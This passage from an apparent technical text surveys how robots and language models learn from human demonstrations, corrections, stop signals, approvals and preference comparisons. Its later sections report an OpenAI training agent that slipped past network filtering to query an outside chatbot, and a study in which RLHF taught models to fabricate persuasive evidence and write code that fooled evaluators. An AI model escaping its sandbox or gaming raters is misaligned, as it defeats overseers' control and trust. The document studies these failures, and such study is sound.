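Owners can narrow down the explanations by choosing what to demonstrate. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing* (2016), compared people who were simply performing a task with people who were trying to teach it. They modelled the teacher's choice as

$$P_{\text{show}}(\xi \mid r) = \frac{P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid \xi)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{\xi'} P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid \xi')^{\alpha}}$$

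$P_{\text{learner}}(r \mid \xi)$ is the probability that a learner would assign to the true reward function $r$ after watching trajectory $\xi$. The sum runs over every trajectory $\xi'$ that the teacher could show, and a larger $\alpha$ means the teacher more strongly prefers the most informative ones. For instance, 2, 18 and 202 are better examples for teaching the idea of even numbers than 2, 2 and 2.

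In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goals. Performers earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and teachers earned one based on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, teachers took a route that distinguished their goal early from the others in 1.82 out of 3 attempts on average, compared with 1.05 for performers.

The second experiment, with 58 people, was closer to the cup problem because the learner had to work out which features mattered. Participants crossed a grid to reach a goal. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or carry a 2-point penalty, giving eight combinations. Every participant knew which colours were safe and earned points for their own crossing. Teachers also earned the points scored by another person, who watched them and then crossed a different grid.

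| Measure | Performers | Teachers |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits on coloured tiles, after reaching the first | 82% | 87% |
| Squares revisited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

Performers took efficient routes, while teachers made detours across several safe colours, stayed on coloured tiles when white ones were available, and went back and forth where two safe colours met. The two groups won similar totals despite the teachers' extra moves. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which Ho and colleagues ran on the routes, recovered the true rewards better from the teachers' routes than from the performers', even though it had no model of teaching.

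A robot that copies actions could do worse with the same demonstrations, since it would also learn to go back and forth. The teachers in the experiment knew exactly what the learner needed to find out, which the cup's owner may not. An owner who assumes that any robot can see how high a cup is has no reason to emphasise the height.

### Written example answers

Language models learn from demonstrations too. In supervised fine-tuning, people write example answers to a set of prompts, and developers train the model to predict each word from the prompt and the words before it. Training reduces the total

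$$L = -\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is word number $t$ of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before that word. This is behaviour cloning, with words as the actions. The researchers behind InstructGPT used it as the opening stage, before training on comparisons.

A model trained only to predict ordinary text may follow a question with more questions, because its training text includes lists of questions. Example answers teach it to reply, and what format, tone and length to use. They also pass on the writer's habits, which Morris and colleagues identified as a drawback of imitation. This happens because the training formula gives no extra weight to the words that make an answer good.

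Compounding errors seem to be less of a problem for language models. In Foster and colleagues' simplified text-generation tests, the length of the text made little difference overall, though the results were less clear-cut than for the game and the walking robot. Physical Intelligence likewise considers the problem smaller for systems that produce a fixed output. That is plausible for a model that writes an answer and stops, but a coding agent is more like the robot, because a wrong early edit changes the files and error messages it has to deal with later.

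Example answers give a model less new information as it improves. If a model already gives the expert's next word a probability of 90%, that word carries 0.15 bits of information, and at 99% it carries 0.014 bits. Once the model writes better than the expert, many of the words it fails to predict are the expert's mistakes and mannerisms, and training on them can make the model worse. Developers then need people who are still better than the model at the task, and there are fewer of them each time the model improves. Physical Intelligence describes a similar limit in robotics, where demonstrations restrict a robot to human speed and reliability.

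### Where the channel breaks

Even when a task is ordinary, the person demonstrating it may do it poorly. Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that people act close to optimally, apart from some random noise, and AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this as wrong in most situations. (Misspecification here means a wrong model of the teacher, rather than a goal outside the hypothesis space.) Suppose that a stiff elbow makes the owner swing every cup out to the left. The robot would wrongly conclude that the owner likes the swing, and more demonstrations would only make it surer, as happens with biased raters.

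Kaufmann and colleagues write that people often do not demonstrate what they would want from a machine. For example, someone late for work may rush across the kitchen with a full cup but still expect a robot to carry it slowly.

Other tasks have no suitable teacher. An owner whose hands shake cannot show a robot how to carry something steadily but can easily see whether it does. A reader may recognise the clearer of two proofs without being able to write either. Judging does not require being good at the task, which Kaufmann and colleagues count as a major advantage over demonstrating.

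Failures are hardest to detect when the reason for an action isn't visible in the action. A pharmacist may look up a dose before writing that it is safe, but the written answer doesn't show the lookup, so a model that imitates it could learn to state doses just as confidently without checking. The cup's owner may carry it low only because drips from a height stain the rug. If the owner later gets rid of the rug, that reason no longer applies, but the recording still shows the cup carried low.

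## Corrections and stops during the task

An owner watching the robot doesn't have to foresee its mistakes. They can push the arm down when the cup starts to rise. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) shows how a robot can learn from that push in time to change how it carries the cup the rest of the way. The robot in the paper tracks the cup's distance from the table but starts out giving that distance the wrong weight in its objective.

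### From a push to a new weight

A push lasts a moment and touches one point on the path, so the robot has to guess what whole path the owner had in mind. It takes its planned path and bends it in the direction of the push:

$$\xi_H = \xi_R + \mu A^{-1} U_H$$

Here $\xi_R$ is the planned path and $\xi_H$ is the bent one. $U_H$ lists the owner's force at every step, which is zero except at the moment of the push. The matrix $A^{-1}$ spreads that single entry over the other steps, so the path gets a gentle curve instead of a kink. $\mu$ sets how far a push of a given strength moves the path.

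The robot then compares the two paths, feature by feature, and changes its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

$\Phi$ adds up each feature over a path, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the bent path has more of a feature than the planned path, that feature's weight goes up.

For example, suppose the cup has five positions left on its way to the table, at heights of 30, 30, 30, 20 and 10 centimetres. The owner pushes down, and the robot bends the path to 26, 22, 24, 17 and 10. Total height falls from 1.20 metres to 0.99. If the robot started with a weight of 0 on height and $\alpha$ is 10, the new weight is $10 \times (-0.21) = -2.1$. Height had no effect on a path's score before the push, and now each metre of total height lowers the score by 2.1 points.

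The robot then plans a new path with the new weights. This path may differ from the bent one, and may well be lower, since the push showed only the direction in which the owner wanted the robot to move. Because the robot has changed its reward function and not just its route, the correction also applies elsewhere in the task. Losey and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves closer to a second table after someone has pushed it towards the first.

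The update rule comes from the choice model in the opening section, with some shortcuts. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people push towards paths that score well and that the true weights are probably near the robot's starting ones. The most probable weights are then those that maximise

$$\theta \cdot \big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert\theta - \theta_{\text{old}}\rVert^2$$

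The first term rewards weights under which the bent path scores better than the planned one, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the slope to zero gives the rule above. With this shortcut, the robot keeps only one best guess and no record of its uncertainty. It therefore cannot detect when two explanations of a push are equally good, and it takes no action to find out which is right.

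Ten people tried the method on a robot arm, in tasks that included keeping a cup upright, near the table or away from a laptop. They also used an arm that gave way to pushes and then went back to its plan. With the learning arm, they used less force and spent less time pushing, and the cup's path came closer to the desired one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning arm 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other arm 1.7. But they did not find the learning arm any more predictable, and one participant said that after a hard push it "would seem to fall into another mode".

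The conditions made the robot's job easier. All ten people had technical backgrounds, and the researchers had shown them the path they were supposed to produce. The robot had only two features to weigh, its speed and the one that mattered in that task. Ordinary owners would have vaguer wishes, and their robots would have more features to weigh and so more ways to misinterpret those wishes.

### The weight nobody meant to change

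Robot arms have many joints, and people rarely manage to push them in exactly one direction. Suppose the owner in the example also pulls the arm slightly towards their own body while pressing it down. The robot has a second weight, which makes it keep its distance from people.

| Feature, summed over five positions | Planned path | Bent path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | 1.20 m | 0.99 m | 0 | −2.1 |
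| Distance from the owner | 3.00 m | 2.88 m | 1.0 | −0.2 |

The cup came an average of 2.4 centimetres closer to the owner, which the owner probably did not notice. But the second weight has changed sign, so the robot now slightly prefers to carry hot coffee near people.

Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning. To address it, they let each correction change only the weight of the feature most correlated with the push. In the table, a robot that simply picked the feature with the largest change would update the weight for height and leave the other at 1.0.

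This works if people correct one thing at a time, but an owner who wants the cup both lower and closer has to push twice. The robot can also choose the wrong feature. If the arm is so awkward that pressing it down drags it 30 centimetres sideways, the robot will update the sideways feature and not the height. The choice also depends on how features are scaled, because a change of 0.2 in metres would be 20 in centimetres. Losey and colleagues put all features on a scale from 0 to 1, which removes the arbitrary units, but the designers still have to decide what counts as a large change.

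Some pushes make sense only together with the next one. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) considers robot arms that have to move a bag past some cabinets without squashing it. Someone might push one arm away from a cabinet, which squeezes the bag, and then move the other arm to make room. A robot that learned from the first push alone could conclude that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag. The paper therefore treats a series of pushes, in order, as evidence for one set of weights.

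All of these methods adjust weights on features the robot already has. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with corrections that indicate the robot is missing a feature.

### Taking over from the robot

Interactive imitation uses the same opportunity without a reward function. Its best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues proposed to remedy compounding errors. The robot starts with ordinary demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The teacher reviews the situations it reached and supplies the action they would have taken in each. The robot adds these examples to its data, retrains on all of it and tries again.

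If the cup swings towards the cabinet door, the data now include what to do about that. The bound on the extra cost improves from $T^2\epsilon$ to roughly

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. The reasoning is short. In each of $T$ steps the robot errs with probability $\epsilon$, and each error costs at most $u$. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1% and mistakes that take three steps to put right, the bound is 3, compared with 100 for plain imitation.

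The improvement depends on mistakes being reversible. If one wrong move spills the coffee and ruins everything after it, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is the same as the old one. The error rate $\epsilon$ is also now an average over situations in the robot's own runs, rather than the teacher's runs as in plain imitation. The robot's runs include many strange positions in which an error rate of 1% may be hard to achieve.

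DAgger also gives the teacher the odd task of saying exactly how they would have moved an arm that they are not controlling. Later methods let the person take the controls instead. Mehta and Losey group several of them with DAgger as ways of learning from both demonstrations and corrections. In HG-DAgger, which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, the person takes over when they see trouble and hands control back when it has passed, and the robot learns from what the person does in between. Jonathan Spencer and colleagues added that the robot can also learn from the times when the person does not step in, since these suggest that it is doing well enough.

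In 2021, Ryan Hoque and colleagues introduced ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot requests help when it rates its situation as unfamiliar or risky, so the person doesn't have to watch all the time. But this wouldn't help the owner of a robot that has no feature for height, because the robot would rate carrying something high as normal.

Takeovers now help produce very reliable robots, at least on narrow tasks. HIL-SERL, a system that Jianlan Luo and colleagues published in 2025, combines them with reinforcement learning. The robot practises on real hardware, for example by inserting memory modules into a circuit board, and a person takes control when it gets stuck. After one to two and a half hours of training per task, it succeeded nearly every time, about twice as often on average as robots trained by imitation. This success wasn't due to takeovers alone, because the robot also practised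 by itself and received an automatic reward for each success. Physical Intelligence's espresso-making robot also improved through a combination of corrections and practice.

### Spoken corrections

People who can't reach the arm, or don't want to, can correct it by speaking. Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues tested this in 2024 with a robot controlled by two models. The upper model chooses a short verbal instruction, which the lower model turns into movement. A person who sees a mistake can say "move a bit to the left", and their words immediately replace the upper model's choice. The robot also records the remark and what its cameras showed at the time. Training on these records improved the upper model's choices in long tasks such as packing a bag, without further demonstrations by remote control.

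A spoken correction takes longer than a push. At 160 words a minute, a six-word remark takes 2.3 seconds, during which an arm that moves ten steps a second covers 23 of the 50 steps in a carry. A push in one of eight directions takes about 0.6 seconds. The remark can make up for the extra time by being more general, since "keep it near the table" applies to every carry, while "down a bit" applies to one. However, Shi and colleagues' robot can act only on words that its lower model can carry out. If nobody has taught that model to follow "near the table", the owner will have to keep saying "down a bit".

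### What the moment of a stop reveals

A stop button is the simplest channel of all, and the earlier calculation gave it a ceiling of 5.7 bits in a 50-step carry, nearly all of them in the timing. To use those bits, the robot needs a model of when people press the button. *MAVRL* supplies one, in which the person becomes more likely to press as the robot's errors pile up. If they haven't stopped the robot yet, the chance that they do so at step $\tau$ is

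$$h(\tau) = 1 - \exp\Big(-\lambda \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} \rho^{\,\tau-t}\,\Delta_t\Big)$$

$\Delta_t$ is how much worse the robot's action at step $t$ was than the best one available, according to the reward function the robot is considering. A large $\lambda$ describes a strict person. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes memory. When $\rho$ is 1, old errors count as much as new ones, and when it is smaller, errors count less as they get older.

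The probability of a stop at exactly step $\tau$ is this chance multiplied by the probability of having got that far:

$$P(\text{stop at } \tau) = h(\tau)\prod_{t=1}^{\tau-1}\big(1-h(t)\big)$$

Suppose that the robot carries the cup well for ten steps and too high from the eleventh, at a cost of 1 point per step, with $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\rho = 1$. If the owner has not already stopped the robot, the chance of a stop is 10% at step 11, 18% at step 12 and 26% at step 13. Overall, the stop is most likely to come at step 13, and the owner has pressed the button by step 14 in 63% of cases.

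A robot can also use this reasoning to infer from the timing of a stop what the owner objected to. Suppose it thinks two explanations are equally likely. Either the owner dislikes high carries, or the owner dislikes the arm's speed, which has been slightly too high since the start, with a penalty of 0.1 points per step. A stop at step 14 has a probability of 18% under the first explanation and 5% under the second, so the robot should be 77% sure that the problem is height. A stop at step 5 would have ruled height out, because the height was still fine then.

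The timing of a stop helps distinguish between explanations for it only if they predict different times. If the cup rose, tilted and drifted towards the laptop all at step 11, a stop at step 14 could equally well be a response to any of the three. A stop also doesn't show what the robot should have done instead. Even a robot that correctly infers that the laptop was the problem still has to find out whether to go left, right or around the back.

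The formula also cannot separate $\lambda$ from $\Delta_t$, because it contains only their product. A strict owner who sees a small fault therefore behaves exactly like a patient owner who sees a large one. Unless the robot knows how strict its owner is, it cannot infer how bad the fault was, however many times the owner stops it.

In *MAVRL*'s simulations, stops gave clear information about what to avoid but little about what to aim for. The simulated people pressed the stop button according to a formula, which real people may not follow. Real people also press it for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a ringing phone.

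### Reaction time and attention

The stop model has no separate term for reaction time, although people need a moment to notice a fault and react. This delay was already a problem in TAMER, which W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009. In TAMER, a person watches a system act and presses one button for approval and another for disapproval. The system learns to predict these signals and chooses the actions it predicts will get the most approval. Because each signal arrives late, TAMER can divide it among recent actions in proportion to how likely each is to have prompted it.

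If people take 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to react, a button press refers to one of the five steps the robot arm took between 0.6 and 0.2 seconds earlier. This narrows the fault from 50 steps to 5 and supplies 3.3 of the 5.6 bits needed to identify it. The remaining 2.3 bits have to come from further signals. The action at fault will keep appearing in the window across these signals, while the actions around it will vary.

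James MacGlashan and colleagues pointed out another difficulty in 2017, when they introduced COACH. People tend to praise a beginner for things they would take for granted in an expert, so the same action can earn approval early in training and silence later. TAMER would treat this as a change in what the person wants. COACH instead treats each signal as a judgement of whether the action was better or worse than the system's usual behaviour, so the fading praise does no harm. It applies each signal to the action taken a fixed time earlier, and with decreasing weight to the actions before that.

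Reaction time matters less than the time people spend waiting for something to react to. If each carry lasts 15 seconds, as in Bajcsy and colleagues' study, and the owner either does nothing or pushes the robot once in one of eight directions, each minute of watching yields at most 10 bits when half the carries need a push. The maximum is 1.7 bits a minute when one in 20 needs a push, and 0.4 when one in 100 does. These figures include what the robot learns when the owner leaves it alone. As the robot improves, each minute of watching yields less information, and the owner finds it harder to stay alert.

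Missed faults do more harm than an absence of data. In the example with the stop button, suppose that the cup spends ten steps too high and nobody presses the button because the owner is in the next room. An attentive owner who cared about height would fail to press it only 0.4% of the time, so a robot that started at even odds would become almost certain that the owner doesn't care. If the robot allowed for a 50% chance that nobody was watching, the probability it assigns to the owner caring would fall only to 33%. Few robots can tell whether anyone is watching.

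### Approving and interrupting language model agents

The best evidence on how people supervise an AI during a task comes from coding agents, which take thousands of small actions while someone watches. The agent can ask permission before each action or continue until the user interrupts.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both approvals and interruptions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every action to watching and stepping in. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't measure how often users should have stepped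 in and didn't.

The reasons for interrupting matter for anyone who wants to learn from it:

| Why users interrupted Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

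Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the shares are approximate. About a third show the agent what was wrong, as the push on the arm does. The two groups of 7% would mislead a system that used *MAVRL*'s formula, because it would count an interruption by a satisfied user who had seen enough as evidence of accumulated error.

The advantage of permission prompts over interruptions is that the answer always arrives before the action. But according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these prompts, whereas they rejected 39% of whole plans the agent presented. By the entropy formula, an answer to a permission prompt can carry at most 0.19 bits on average, and an answer to a plan 0.96 bits. Plans take longer to read, but there are far fewer of them, and each covers many actions.

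To test whether people who approve most commands still refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

Approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe when people approve dangerous commands almost as often as safe ones. If 1% of commands are dangerous, and people approve 97% of the safe ones and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, an approved command still has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous.

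The testers were working in a test environment, where losing a file would not have harmed them, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. People may take more care with their own code. But the company also found a difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that people tire of confirming things and that the checker is an improvement, but notes that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

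Since August 2026 the checker has been the default for new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans. It blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, and it returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row. This protects people from disasters better than approving actions manually did. But the checker was not meant to catch matters of taste, such as a working program written in a style the user dislikes. Only the user can object to those, and with fewer approval prompts they have fewer chances to notice them.

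The agent can get some of the missing information by asking. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. As with ThriftyDAgger, this depends on the agent recognising when it needs to ask.

The longest stretches without human signal are getting longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If a user steps in after 45 minutes, the wrong decision could be almost anywhere in the work. A stop alone would give the system almost no help in finding it, but the user can name the fault in a typed message.

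### How long a halt takes

A large AI system takes time to stop after someone presses stop. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists it among the company's safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 explains in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that the delay arises because the system stores its permission checks briefly instead of repeating them constantly. OpenAI is working to eliminate the delay.

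Such a button would be too slow for a robot whose whole carry takes five seconds. It is quick enough for a training run, where the time before anyone decides to press it matters much more. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training found a gap in its network filtering and began sending questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

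If that person had ordered a halt on seeing the alert, and the halt had taken the full 35 seconds, the agent would have been offline within 16 minutes of its first question instead of about 160. About 15 of those 16 minutes would still have passed before anyone knew there was something to stop. The agent learned nothing from the episode because OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. The engineers responded by adding blocks in two independent layers of the network.

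## Ratings and comparisons after the task

After an AI system finishes a task, a person can no longer change how the system did it but can still judge the result. Developers of language models rely heavily on such judgements, usually thousands of comparisons between two answers to the same prompt.

### From a choice to a reward model

The usual way to interpret such a choice is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers result $A$ to result $B$ as

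$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

where $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of the two results. This is the choice model from the opening section with two options and a $\beta$ of 1. Only the gap between the scores matters. A lead of one point gives the better result a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives it 95%.

The scores come from a reward model, a learned model that predicts human judgements. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model from a language model by replacing the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability that the formula gives to the choices people made.

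The same update works on a robot that tracks only two things, the cup's average height in units of 10 centimetres and the carry's duration in seconds. Suppose its reward model starts with a weight of 0 on height and −0.5 on time, so quicker carries score higher. The owner sees the two carries below and picks the low one.

| | Low carry | High carry |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 1 | 3 |
| Time | 8 | 6 |
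| Score before the update | −4.0 | −3.0 |
| Score after the update | −3.0 | −2.6 |

Before the update, the model gave the low carry a 27% chance of winning. The weights change by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,(1-p)\,\big(\phi(A) - \phi(B)\big)$$

where $A$ is the chosen carry, $\phi$ lists the features of a carry, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the choice, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the weight on height changes by $0.1 \times 0.73 \times (-2)$, or −0.15. The weight on time rises by the same amount, to −0.35. The model now gives the low carry a 40% chance. If it had given that carry 95% to begin with, the weights would have moved only about a fifteenth as far.

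Like an imprecise push, a comparison can cause unintended learning. Here the low carry was also two seconds slower, so the weight on time changed as much as the weight on height. If both carries had taken the same time, only the weight on height would have changed.

### Training against the reward model

A fitted reward model can score any number of new outputs without asking anyone. Kaufmann and colleagues count this among the main benefits of learning one, since a limited set of human labels can then guide training on unlabelled attempts. The standard objective, as Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, write it, is to maximise

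$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of it from before this stage. The KL term measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

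The penalty exists because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of answer people compared, and it may be badly wrong about others. If training could maximise the objective exactly, it would multiply each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and then rescale. If the reward model overrates flattering answers by one point, that error makes them 2.7 times as likely relative to other answers when $\lambda$ is 1, and 22,000 times as likely when $\lambda$ is 0.1.

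Over-optimisation means training so hard against a reward model that its score rises while real quality falls. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. An AI judge picked the winner of each comparison during training and also assessed the trained models. With a weak judge, the trained models often beat their starting versions more than 90% of the time, yet their accuracy on general benchmarks could fall by over 10%. With stronger judges, the measured gains were smaller and the models lost less ability, so anyone relying only on the judge's verdicts would have ranked the worst runs as the best. All the models had 7 billion parameters or fewer, so the numbers may not apply to the largest systems.

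### What a score means

A rating out of ten can convey more information than a comparison, but it is harder to interpret. Ratings are ordinal: they put results in order without showing how far apart they are, so *MAVRL* uses quality bands of different widths. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) applies a similar idea to comparisons in which people also say how much better one answer is. It learns from the data how large a score gap separates each level of preference from the next.

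People may also use only part of the scale. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), a project on generating research questions, annotators rated questions from 1 to 5, and over 85% of their ratings were 1 or 5. Ratings distributed like that carry at most 1.7 bits each, compared with 2.3 bits for ratings spread evenly across the five points.

Each rater also has a personal scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, studied 1,394 people who had scored language model answers from 0 to 100. Some stretched the scale, some compressed it, and some started from a higher baseline. Raj modelled each person's score as a straight line,

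$$s = a_j\, r + b_j$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $a_j$ is how strongly person $j$ reacts to a difference in quality, and $b_j$ is that person's baseline.

One line for everybody gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points, and a separate line for each person reduced it to 23.7. The separate lines were unreliable for people with few ratings, so Raj blended each one with the average line, giving the average more weight when the person's own line was more uncertain. This reduced the error to 23.3 points, 8.6% below the single line, but an error of that size on a 100-point scale still leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained.

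Comparisons avoid the problem of personal scales. A harsh rater marks both answers down, which doesn't change which one wins.

They also reduce people's habit of scoring behavior against what they expected, the problem that led to COACH. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to cross a grid by rating every step from −50 to 50. Each person's dog behaved badly, tolerably or well for the first two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same tolerable route, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step.

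| How the dog had behaved before | Average rating of the same step |
|---|---|
| Badly | +9.8 |
| Tolerably | −18.3 |
| Well | −10.8 |

The gap between the last two rows could be due to chance, but the change from praise to punishment was clear. A reward model that treated these ratings as direct measures of quality would score the step as both good and bad. People who have grown used to a better chatbot may similarly mark down an answer they would once have praised. Someone comparing two answers can judge each against the other.

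### Why language models came to depend on it

Comparisons became the standard channel for language models even though they convey so little information, partly because raters can work whenever it suits them. A person who corrects a robot by pushing its arm has to watch it while it carries the object, whereas Kaufmann and colleagues describe feedback that people can give later, while the system continues without waiting for them.

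Because judging a task takes less skill than doing it, a system can also surpass its raters. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) reports a case where agents trained on human feedback became better at the task than their trainers.

The third advantage of comparisons is that developers can collect new ones on a model's latest answers as it improves, so raters spend their time on mistakes it still makes. Asghari and colleagues found that updating both the reward model and the language model after each batch of 64 comparisons gave much better results than collecting every comparison from the starting model, with the same number of labels.

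### One verdict for the whole answer

In the same method, a verdict is a crude signal for a long answer because it applies equally to every word. The language model writes two answers, and the reward model estimates the probability $p$ that a person would prefer the first. Training then makes the first answer more or less likely in proportion to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. If $p$ is 0.8, every word of the first answer gets a signal of +0.3, including the words in any false sentence, and every word of the second gets −0.3, even where that answer is correct.

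These errors average out only over many answers. Suppose a needless apology lowers an answer's score by 1 point, and everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points. It would take 72 answers with the apology and 72 without it for the difference between their average scores to reach twice its standard error. A rater who could mark the apology would identify it in one answer.

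In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label the individual steps of model-written solutions to competition maths problems, and collected about 800,000 labels. They trained one reward model on the step labels and another on whether the final answer was correct. Each reward model then picked one solution per problem from a large set of attempts. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution for 78% of problems, and the model trained on final answers did so for 72%. The two models had learned from different sets of solutions, so the step labels may not explain the whole gap.

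Prose rarely divides into steps that raters can mark right or wrong, but they can mark passages they like or dislike. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to highlight what they liked and disliked in pairs of answers and to tick reasons. Annotators marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. This took 455 seconds per pair, only slightly longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer, because annotators spent most of their time reading.

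A language model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time. Each rewrite gave a new comparison, with the version after the edit as the winner. CH-Wang and colleagues trained models on different sets of comparisons and had people judge the results:

| Training comparisons | Elo score from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 1383 |
| Two original answers, ranked by a person | 1465 |
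| An original answer and the same answer after one edit | 1525 |
| An original answer and its full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every edit in turn | 1634 |

The best method took 9% more of the annotators' time, and its model led the one trained on ordinary comparisons by 169 Elo points. A model with that lead should beat the other about 73% of the time. The estimate is imprecise, since the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points.

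The marks may not account for all of the benefit. The raters also gave reasons, and a language model used their feedback to write better text, so the experiment cannot separate the value of knowing where a fault is from the value of knowing what it is. Annotators rarely marked the same passages, so the absence of a mark is only weak evidence that a passage has no faults.

### What raters cannot see

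More detailed ratings don't help with a fault that the rater has missed. If raters reward answers that look right, training can make answers look better without making them more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how this affects the people doing the rating. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on human judgements.)

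Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In the first, a model answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. With the story in front of them, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test each one. The researchers trained the story model against two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple checks that people tend to write.

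Training raised the share of outputs that the evaluators accepted by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct.

| Task and source of reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgements of similar arguments | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Stories, general chatbot comparisons | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
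| Programming, two easiest tests | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. They spent as long on the trained models' work as before, and slightly longer on the programs, so they hadn't become careless. The story model had learned to invent more convincing evidence. The programming model's code was harder to read, and its wrong programs could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

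Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute how much this reveals about normal training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models never received the story at all. Under those conditions, training cannot teach a model to answer correctly and can only make it more persuasive.

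Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the chatbot-based reward model, using full stories, a newer language model and prompts that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They tested only this setting and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They report that the original paper's first author considers the limited information part of the design, because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either.

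The critique does not undermine the measurements of human error, so there is good evidence that a model can become better at fooling people without anyone intending it. There is much weaker evidence that ordinary training does this to the same extent. The result depended on whether the reward model and the language model had the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, which is worrying for tasks too long or too difficult for raters to check.

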